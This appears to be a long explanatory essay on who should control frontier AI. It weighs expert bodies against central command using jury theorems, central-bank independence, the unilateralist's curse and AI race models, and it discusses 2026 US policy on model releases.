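# Who should control frontier AI: the case for small expert bodies and central command, and the case against

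## What it means to control frontier AI, and who does so now

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write prose, program computers and answer science questions, while a narrow one can only do a task such as playing chess or ranking search results. Some people want a small body of specialists to decide what frontier AI companies may build and release. Others want a single national or international authority whose orders bind everyone who develops or uses the technology. Some opponents of both approaches would leave most decisions to competing companies and their customers, while others would give them to legislatures, courts and citizens.

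The US government largely left AI companies to police themselves until 2026, when it began to intervene in the release of particular models. The companies still hold a great deal of power. According to the Hindustan Times, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told The Economist in December 2026 that history would be "stunned" by the authority of three executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, and he called on governments to step in. That leaves open what governments should control and who in government should control it.

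### The basic terms

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules that programmers wrote. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs on example data are good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections in the model's network. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it or train it further on data they choose, which engineers call fine-tuning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that the largest reported models have had about a trillion parameters for three years, though the leading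 US companies no longer publish their figures. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. The unit for training is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Outsiders can often estimate a training run's compute even when the developer keeps it secret, because it follows roughly from the hardware:

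training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed reached in practice × seconds of training

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. (The numbers are illustrative, but a run of 100 days is realistic for a leading model.)

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues reserve "open source" for models whose other essential parts, such as the code and the training data, are also public under terms that let people use and change them freely. Few developers release that much. Stanford HAI found open-source training code for 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Under the most common arrangement, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send requests over the internet through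 an application programming interface (API).

"Frontier" is the least settled of these words. Bengio and colleagues use it for "particularly capable general-purpose AI", so the line moves whenever a better system appears. The US government's definition is narrower. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified measure of their skill at cyber operations. On that wording, a model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking could be at the frontier in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the government's category. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, federal agencies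 must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the legal meaning is the same for now.

### Four objects of control

Controlling frontier AI can mean deciding whether a system is trained, who holds its weights, who may use which of its capabilities, or what they may use the system for. Each kind of control requires different means, and different people have them.

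Preventing a system from existing at all requires action before training, through permits, money, and access to chips and data centres. The United States has no permit for training. Executive Order 14409 expressly states that it authorises no mandatory licence for developing or releasing models, and a commentary on the legal site Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one unless an existing statute or a new act of Congress authorised it.

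A company that holds a trained model's weights can keep them private and publish them later, but once it has published them, it cannot recall the copies. The US government has so far accepted this. In August 2026 it settled a voluntary framework for cooperating with developers before they release a model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

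Control over capabilities is finer-grained, because the holder of the weights can offer the same underlying model to different people with different limits. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. A government can also treat users differently. Under Executive Order 14409, officials may help a developer choose the "trusted partners" who receive a covered model early, and a June 2026 order barred foreigners from using Fable 5.

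Purposes are the hardest of the four to police, because two people with identical access can use it very differently, and their accounts don't show what they intend. Developers write conditions on use into their contracts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts how Anthropic tried to insist on safeguards for the military use of its Claude models, and how the US government responded by calling the company a supply-chain risk. Criminal law also covers purposes, though mostly after the harm is done. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

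The four are not independent. Whoever holds the weights privately can also limit capabilities and set conditions on purposes, since every request passes through the holder's machines. Publishing the weights gives up the power to limit capabilities and most of the power to set conditions on purposes, because users can remove an open model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. The remaining conditions are those set by law. Control over purposes does not bring control over the others in the same way. For example, a court that punishes fraud committed with a model has no say over whether a company trains the next one. Someone can therefore consistently want one strict authority over access to, say, weapons-related biology and no authority over training, or the reverse.

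### How many centres, and who sits in them

Most of the debate mixes two further questions. The first is whether a single authority decides or many bodies decide separately. The second is whether the people who decide do so because of what they know, or because they won an election, hold an office or own the asset. An expert body here means a small group that decides because of its specialist knowledge. Central command means one authority, whoever sits in it, whose orders bind everyone who develops or uses the technology. The two can exist together or separately.

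| | Specialists decide | Non-specialists decide |
|---|---|---|
| **One centre** | The US car-safety regulator, which crash-tests vehicles and sets national standards | A president who has a model withdrawn from public use |
| **Many centres** | AI companies' safety staff, writing rules for their own company only | Schools, employers and public agencies, each deciding where to use AI |

Researchers at the car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash cars with dummies inside into walls, publish the data and set standards for the whole country. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares this agency with the Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models, which has no permanent head and about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The AI centre has specialists, but it only advises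 those who decide, so it is not in the table. It is uncertain whether a body like the car regulator could do the same work for AI. A second commentary in Just Security, which weighed the US drug regulator as a model, conceded that scientists can test a drug as a discrete compound with a known formula, while an AI system consists of billions of numerical parameters.

A president's command is central because it binds every company within reach of US law, but it is not expert, because its force comes from the office. Presidents can take expert advice, and Executive Order 14409 builds some in by giving the NSA director a role, but they are free to ignore it or look elsewhere. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the two men Trump first put in charge of AI policy, had expertise in technology investment, as the Associated Press points out, and not in the technical evaluation of models. Officials issued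 the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, while agencies had 60 days to develop the NSA's testing process. They therefore acted without the procedure the president had just asked for, though they may have had good technical advice from elsewhere.

Self-regulation by a profession is the opposite arrangement, with specialists in charge but no central command. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a "frontier AI safety framework" in 2025, a document in which a developer describes how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Specialists do much of this work, and no company's framework binds a competitor. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves this arrangement much as it was. Its six signatories, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors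 by the end of the year, and to have a board committee in each company review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls, which is a step towards a common rule, but the accord is voluntary. Specialists don't have full control within the companies either. A company's engineers know a great deal about its models, but executives and directors, whose power comes from ownership and appointment, can overrule them, so a company counts as an example of specialist control only to the extent that it lets its specialists decide.

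The bottom right cell is the easiest to overlook. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026), a *Newsweek* opinion piece, gives the example of a teacher who decides whether a tool belongs in the classroom. The teacher controls what AI is used for in one small place but has no control over its training or weights.

Whether control has "one centre" also depends on where one draws the boundary. The White House is a single centre for American developers but one of many for the world. A source told Axios that the US framework works because companies want to be in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that." So a good record for the car regulator would support giving specialists national authority, but would do little to support a president's discretion or a world agency. A badly judged presidential order counts against central command without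 safeguards, but barely changes the case for expert bodies.

### Who holds control in late 2026

Companies decide which systems to train, and they hold most of the weights. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, industry alone produced 87 of 95 notable models (91.6 per cent) and academia alone produced one. The largest producers were OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). These figures rest on a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, and a notable model need not be a frontier one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders at the frontier. These companies depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.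 Governments influence training chiefly by paying for it. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes public computing power for Indian developers, European funds for "AI factories", sovereign wealth in the Gulf, and reported talks about a 5 per cent US government stake in OpenAI. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, choose what to train but give up exclusive possession of the weights when they release them. The UK's AI institute estimates that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skill.

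Control over capabilities and purposes is more divided. Companies set the terms for every model they offer through an API, the most common form of release in 2025 (45 of the 95). The US executive now has some influence over who gets a new model and when. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted, though the company objected to such a process as a long-term default. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. Its extent is hard to judge because, as the think tank's Adam Conner wrote in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in October and outsiders did not know which models it covered. China's government has more power and can veto which AI products its citizens use and what content those products produce, according to the James Madison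 Institute, a think tank that opposes giving Washington a similar power. European law addresses consequences, and Kalash notes that the EU's new product-liability rules make producers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. Schools, employers and public agencies decide many everyday uses for themselves. The developer of an open-weight model can forbid some uses in its licence, but it cannot see how people use copies they run on their own machines.

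## The argument that specialists should decide

Few of the people who controlled frontier AI in late 2026 held that power mainly because of their knowledge. Executives gained it through ownership and appointment, and the US president through election. An old tradition in political philosophy holds that power should depend first on knowledge. The American political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued against this tradition, called it guardianship, meaning rule by a minority specially qualified to govern. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) wrote that it has always been the main rival to democratic ideas.

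### From Plato to Brennan

The argument for guardianship has four premises:

1. Governing well takes knowledge, both of what is good for the community and of how to achieve it.
2. Most people lack this knowledge.
3. A few people have it, or could acquire it with training.
4. Those few would use their power for the common good.

If all four are true, the few should have the final say.

*The Republic*, Plato's dialogue from the fourth century BC, supports the first two premises with a story about a ship. The captain is strong but half deaf and short-sighted, and he knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to steer, and they deny that anyone can teach it. Only one man has studied the stars and winds, and they dismiss him as a star-gazer. For the third premise, Plato describes candidates who learn quickly, remember well and have had years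 of education. For the fourth, he argues that someone with a strong desire to learn has less desire left for money and pleasure, and he compares this to a stream diverted into another channel.

Plato also saw how the fourth premise could go wrong. His Socrates agrees that most people who make philosophy their life's work turn out badly. He explains that gifted young people attract flatterers who want to get hold of their future power.

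In his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), Dahl tested the argument on what he considered its most favourable case, nuclear weapons. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), an extract published in Chile, he observed that few policies are as complex as those on nuclear weapons and that none could affect more people. The case for putting specialists in charge of frontier AI also appeals to complexity and high stakes.

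In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan turns the second premise into a complaint about injustice. He imagines three juries. One ignores the trial, another relies on wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that the defendant would have no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even a correct one. From this he derives a "competence principle" that it is unjust to change people's lives significantly by force when those who decide are incompetent or decide incompetently. Since voters choose governments that change people's lives in this way, he thinks they owe one another competence too.

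Brennan later developed the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know, in *Against Democracy* (2016). A Cato Institute review of the book describes two ways to introduce it. One is to require people to pass an exam to vote or to cast extra votes. The other is to give an "epistocratic council" the power to veto any democratic decision.

This supports a small AI board less than it first seems to. In a lecture summary on the University of Oslo's page *Jason Brennan (Georgetown University)*, Brennan calls epistocracy a form of "the rule of the many", and millions of people could pass a civics exam. Only the council resembles a body of specialists. His principle also applies to each decision separately, so a good record elsewhere doesn't excuse a bad decision. A board of machine-learning researchers that ruled competently on computer security and then guessed about biological weapons would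 violate the principle.

### Five specialists or a thousand voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem in 1785 that helps to show when a few good judges do better than many poor ones. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that an odd number of people, n, vote on it. Each is right with probability p, and one person's errors tell us nothing about another's. Then

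probability that the majority is right = sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. For five specialists who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277. These add up to about 94 per cent.

| Who votes | Each person is right | The majority is right |
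|---|---|---|
| 5 specialists | 80% | 94% |
| 1,001 voters | 49% | 26% |
| 1,001 voters | 51% | 74% |
| 1,001 voters | 52.5% | 94% |
| 1,001 voters | 55% | 99.9% |

The five specialists easily outperform voters who are barely better than chance, but the voters match them once each is right 52.5 per cent of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more reliably wrong. The theorem therefore supports the large electorate for someone who thinks the public is slightly better than chance on a question about AI, and the five specialists for someone who thinks a popular misconception has pushed the public below chance.

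All these figures assume independent errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this is rarely realistic because people who share evidence, concepts or methods tend to be right or wrong together, even if they vote in secret and never speak to one another. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels have this problem because their members all look at the same evidence.

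Suppose that the five specialists had the same training and work for similar companies. On four questions in five, this background helps them, and each is right 95 per cent of the time. On the rest it misleads them, and each is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each specialist is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 81 per cent of the time, and the majority of a panel of 1,001 similar people would do no better than 80 per cent. When their background misled them, about four in five members of the large panel would agree on the wrong answer, and outsiders could easily mistake this agreement for a scientific consensus.

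Voters also share sources of error, such as the news they watch, so 1,001 voters provide fewer than 1,001 independent judgements. But their training and jobs probably vary more than those of five AI researchers. A panel can gain some independence by recruiting from several disciplines and employers. Some of those recruits may know less about machine learning, and whether the added independence makes up for that depends on how much less they know.

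### Secrecy and speed

Even people who trust voters may think some decisions can't wait for a vote or can't be explained in public. A stolen model can spread in hours, while legislatures take months to pass a law. An evaluator who finds that a model can break into hospital networks can't publish the method without giving it to criminals. Executive Order 14409 reflects this concern, since its measure of cyber skill is classified.

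Nuclear weapons raised both problems first. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes a 1953 essay in which Dahl himself conceded that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, traces the conflict between nuclear weapons and democracy partly to the weapons' features and partly to assumptions about what nuclear strategy requires, so some of the difficulty may be a matter of choice. Secrecy can also hide the mistakes and abuses of those it protects. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives the example of French tests in Polynesia, where secrecy made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radioactive poisoning.

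These arguments favour a small body that can keep secrets and act fast, but a president without technical training can do both as well as a panel of scientists. In June 2026, for example, officials acted fast against Anthropic's models without waiting for the expert testing process. Legislatures can also prepare for emergencies by deciding who may act, on what evidence and for how long.

### The central bank as a model

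Independent central banks are a working example of specialists with real power. They set interest rates without taking orders from the government, but the classic argument for their independence doesn't require them to know more than the government does. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott identified a problem called time inconsistency: a policy may be the best one to promise and yet no longer be the best one to carry out once people have believed the promise. A simplified version takes one line:

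government's loss = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expect when they agree on wages. b measures how much the government values the temporary boost to employment from surprise inflation. Once wages are set, the government does best by choosing π = b. Workers and firms foresee this and expect b, so employment gets no boost and inflation is b instead of zero. Promising zero inflation doesn't solve this, because if people believed the promise, the government would gain by breaking it.

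In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the typical voter does. If the banker gives inflation twice the weight in the formula, inflation falls to b/2, and average employment is no lower. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) describes central bank independence, combined with Rogoff's conservative banker, as a natural answer to the problem.

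Governments could fall into the same trap over AI. Suppose one announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test. It may relent if a company has spent billions on a model that fails and an election is near, and companies that expect this will build such models anyway. An agency whose head the president couldn't easily dismiss would make the threat more credible. The agency would need that independence and a reputation for caution, but its staff wouldn't need to know more than the president's advisers.

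Early evidence from central banks favoured letting specialists decide. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 OECD countries and found that politically controlled central banks tended to produce higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little difference to growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to have almost no drawbacks. The Week's *Why the independence of central banks is overrated* explains that they used a very simple method, plotting a measure of independence against economic indicators for 1955 to 1988.

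Later writers questioned what such comparisons prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* argues that independence may be only the immediate cause of low inflation. A public that hates inflation, for example, might demand both an independent bank and stable prices. It also questions how researchers turned legal rules into scores and why they mixed periods of fixed and floating exchange rates.

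Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that central bank independence was associated with falling inflation mainly in countries with intermediate constraints on politicians. Countries with strong constraints had less need for reform, and where constraints were weak, rulers could ignore it. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but this did little to restrain the government's monetary policy. In Colombia and Argentina, inflation fell after the reforms of the early 1990s but government spending rose, perhaps because politicians found another way to reward their supporters. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and that many countries made their central banks independent alongside other measures against inflation.

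Newer data make the case for independence look stronger again. Using an index of central bank independence that covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, Athanasopoulos and colleagues estimate that moving from the lowest quarter of the index to the highest eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 in developing ones. The larger effect in developing economies is somewhat at odds with the Zimbabwean example, though not all developing countries have weak constraints on their rulers. Delegation probably helps to control inflation, at least where politicians obey the law that sets it up. An AI agency would depend on the same condition, and political pressure might move to decisions outside its remit, such as military purchases.

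The analogy with central banks fails because an AI authority would have no single measurable target. Acemoglu and colleagues chose to study central banks because inflation is a much clearer goal than those of most other reforms. Governments publish the inflation rate, so everyone can see when a bank has missed its target. An AI authority would have to prevent rare catastrophes while protecting useful products, competition, privacy and national security, and no index combines these aims. If five years passed without a disaster, the public couldn't tell whether the authority had prevented one or had blocked harmless systems. The authority also couldn't recall a model's weights once they were published, whereas a central bank can change course at its next meeting.

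A body with a narrower task, such as testing whether models can carry out specified cyberattacks, would be more like a central bank, but it would leave most of the hard choices to someone else.

### Dahl's objections and the replies

Dahl thought guardianship failed on those choices. A weapons engineer can estimate how many people a missile would kill, but has no special training in judging whether a government may threaten to fire it. He suspected that specialisation might even dull people's moral sense, and noted that it leaves them knowing less about other subjects.

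Choices about risk also depend on values. Dahl compared two nuclear strategies, one with a better chance of avoiding war but total destruction if war came, and the other with a worse chance but fewer deaths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first carries a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone in the country and the second a 20 per cent risk of killing a quarter of the population. The expected number of deaths is the same. An expert who knew these probabilities exactly still couldn't deduce which strategy to choose, because that depends on how much worse it is to lose the whole country than part of it. Many decisions about AI have this form, including whether to accept frequent small harms from open models to reduce the chance that one company gains enormous power.

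Experts aren't especially consistent about risk either. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and the other would have a one in three chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. Most people chose the first, but when the researchers reworded the same options, most chose the second. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

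Dahl also doubted that guardians would stay honest in power without popular control, and he thought that no regime had found a satisfactory way to choose, train and dismiss them. He did not object to expert advice, and in *On Democracy* he repeats the old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top".

He also distinguished delegating authority from giving it away. He argued in the 1985 book, as quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy*, that people who know too little to set safe terms for delegation "simply lose control over crucial decisions". He proposed panels of ordinary citizens as part of the remedy. By this test, central banks hold delegated authority, since legislatures can take it back. Athanasopoulos and colleagues counted 348 reforms that increased central banks' independence and 95 that reduced it.

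Defenders of guardianship have a good reply to the moral objection. Dahl shows at most that specialists are no better than other people at moral judgement. If specialists are equally good at it and know the facts much better, they are still better qualified overall. Dahl's best answer is that rulers tend to neglect people who have no vote, even when they mean well, and that greater knowledge doesn't correct this. Separately, people might object to rulers they hadn't consented to, even if those rulers always chose well.

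Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies to Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably develop further than others. That is hard to deny, but someone still has to identify those people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens are more competent but rejects epistocracy because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are. It is easier to identify people with technical skills, which examiners can test, than people with the wisdom to govern.

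A more modest proposal is for the legislature to decide how much risk is acceptable and for specialists to decide which AI systems exceed it. This abandons guardianship in Dahl's sense, because elected politicians keep the final say, but it would still give specialists a great deal of influence. It works only if the specialists can estimate the risk. If a law allowed a one-in-a-million chance of mass casualties per year and nobody could calculate that chance for a particular model, the specialists would end up judging the model by their own attitudes to risk.

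### Do AI specialists know enough?

Dahl doubted that expertise helps much with prediction. He cited a 1980 review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that experts in many fields predicted little better than laypeople. The review is old and can't settle the question for AI, but there are reasons to doubt that expertise helps much with prediction there either.

AI specialists disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive. Different definitions explain some of the spread, but forecasts that far apart can't all be nearly right. Specialists' accuracy on a question such as whether the next generation of models will escape its developers' control is therefore probably below the 80 per cent in the jury example.

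Specialists' judgment may deserve more trust on questions they can test. They can give a finished model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, and the UK's AI institute has estimated, to within a few months, how far open models lag in cyber skill. So the case for specialists is stronger for decisions about who may use an existing model than about whether to train a new one. A ban on training depends on a forecast, because the system doesn't exist yet.

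Another difficulty is the range of knowledge required. Dahl suggested testing anyone who claims to have a general science of government by asking them to propose policies in a dozen areas and having experts in each area examine the answers. Decisions about frontier AI involve biology, military strategy and employment as well as computing, and even a brilliant machine-learning researcher is a layperson in most of these.

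Many of the specialists who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that a specialist body would have to control. Industry produces nearly all notable models, so most people who have experience building them gained it there. Their salaries and shares may depend on the next release, which gives them a reason to play down its dangers. They could also exaggerate the dangers to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Neither motive shows that a particular person is wrong, but panel members who share an employer may lean the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

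Excluding the companies' specialists would mean losing knowledge that few others have, since outsiders seldom see unreleased models. Governments could train and pay their own specialists, but the US centre for testing AI models has a small budget and can hire few people in competition with the companies. A government could also hire from the companies and forbid its recruits to hold shares in them. That would address the recruits' financial interest, but not the beliefs they formed at work. John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, met distinguished scientists whose convictions bordered on religion. In remarks that Dahl cites, he complained that they presented small possibilities as certainties.

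## The argument that fewer decision-makers mean fewer catastrophes

Even well-informed, well-meaning people sometimes misjudge a danger. If each of them can act alone, the most optimistic one in effect decides for everybody. This is a reason to limit how many people can act, however expert they are, so it supports central command more than it supports expert bodies.

### The unilateralist's curse

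*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one of several actors can do something alone, a harmful act becomes likely even if all of them want what is best for everyone, because only one has to underestimate the harm. The paper uses the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who was one of many people who could have introduced rabbits to Australia. In 1859 he had a dozen or two shipped from Europe, expecting them to do little harm and to give him something to hunt. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

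Their model is short. Let p be the chance that a single actor mistakes a harmful act for a good one. If N actors judge independently, then

chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that the act's true value is −1, where anything below zero is harmful, and that each actor's estimate contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive, which requires an overestimate of more than 1, so the probability p that a given actor goes ahead is 16 per cent. The chance that all five actors hold back is 0.84^5, or 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. The same arithmetic gives the chances for other rules, and for a good act with a value of +1.

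| Who decides | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 99.99% |
| Any one of twenty | 97% | almost 100% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

By these figures, a majority vote is safer than a lone commander. Replacing five independent actors with one cuts the chance of the harmful act from 58 to 16 per cent, but having the five decide by majority vote cuts it to 3 per cent, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule under which only the tallest actor may decide. The rule removes the group's bias towards action but doesn't correct the tallest actor's own errors. A majority vote is still central control in one sense, since the result binds all five, so the model supports a single binding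 decision if several people make it.

Requiring unanimity overcorrects, because any one actor can then block a good act. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

The argument applies well to publishing a frontier model's weights. If twenty companies hold similar models and nineteen think publication too dangerous, the twentieth can still publish, and nobody can recall the copies. The argument applies less well to selling access through an API, since a company that has made a mistake can withdraw the model. A national law wouldn't fully solve the problem because it would bind only the companies in one country, and the rules of the most permissive country would then determine what gets published.

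In principle the actors could avoid the curse without any authority over them. Each would consider what being the only one in favour would imply, and would act only if its estimate of the act's value was clearly positive. Under the paper's assumptions, the right threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. In the example above, four actors who followed this rule would go ahead with the harmful act about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50. But they would all have to know roughly how many others there were and use the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues think people usually can't reason this way in practice.

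The paper concedes that it is not at all clear the world would be better off if people had always deferred to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, quotes this concession against the paper.

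Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier generations deferred too much to authority, so the unilateralist's curse may have corrected for that. A vote could also include people who can't act themselves, and many of them might have supported Ellsberg's leak. A wider vote works badly for dangerous secrets, though, because outsiders can't judge a secret without learning it.

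In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also worry that better coordination helps groups that are already powerful. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. A handful of AI companies that learned to coordinate on dangerous releases could also coordinate to keep out competitors.

### The urn of inventions

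The unilateralist's curse concerns well-meaning actors, and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) extends the concern to malicious ones. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, and once drawn, a ball can't be put back. As an example, he imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but the secret would leak or somebody would rediscover it, and out of millions of people a few would use it.

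His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

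- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Easy mass destruction is one of several dangers on his list. A technology could also give an advantage to whichever state struck first, give millions of people a reason to do things that are slightly harmful individually but disastrous together, or have a flaw that nobody noticed before using it.

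Bostrom argues that only two changes would protect the world against most of these dangers. One is preventive policing good enough to stop practically anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to compel states. At the extreme, the policing would require everybody to wear a device with cameras and microphones, and AI would pass suspicious behaviour to human officers. He calculates that this would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. He thinks a partial measure, such as halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation, would lower the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some of these weapons would need only a single user to cause the catastrophe.

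He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't say whether his remedies should be adopted, and he says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he considers them well known. He does warn that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a bad ideology took hold in it, that government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

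How far Bostrom's argument applies to frontier AI depends largely on who has the weights. If an open-weight model enabled one person to kill millions, the world would be close to his case of the glass and the battery. If only a few companies held such a model, much would depend on their incentives. The argument supports only a power to stop what nearly everybody condemns and to settle disputes that could end in devastation. It doesn't justify a general authority over AI products, or a special role for experts, since police and diplomats could do most of this work.

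### Races between companies

A few companies with valuable secrets may still take too many risks if each wants to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between n teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. Hostility, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

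Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only when the team wins, and it does so one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose from being careless. The next table sets μ at 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

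| Teams | Risk of disaster, hostility 1 | Risk of disaster, hostility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it usually helps to encourage teams to merge. But halving the hostility between teams does as much good as halving their number, because both enter the formula in the same way. Trust, shared discoveries and common aims could therefore replace some mergers. It also helps if ability matters more than corner-cutting, because recklessness then gives less of an advantage.

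The model has one exception, in which adding teams lowers the risk of catastrophe. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If hostility is 0.5 and μ is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

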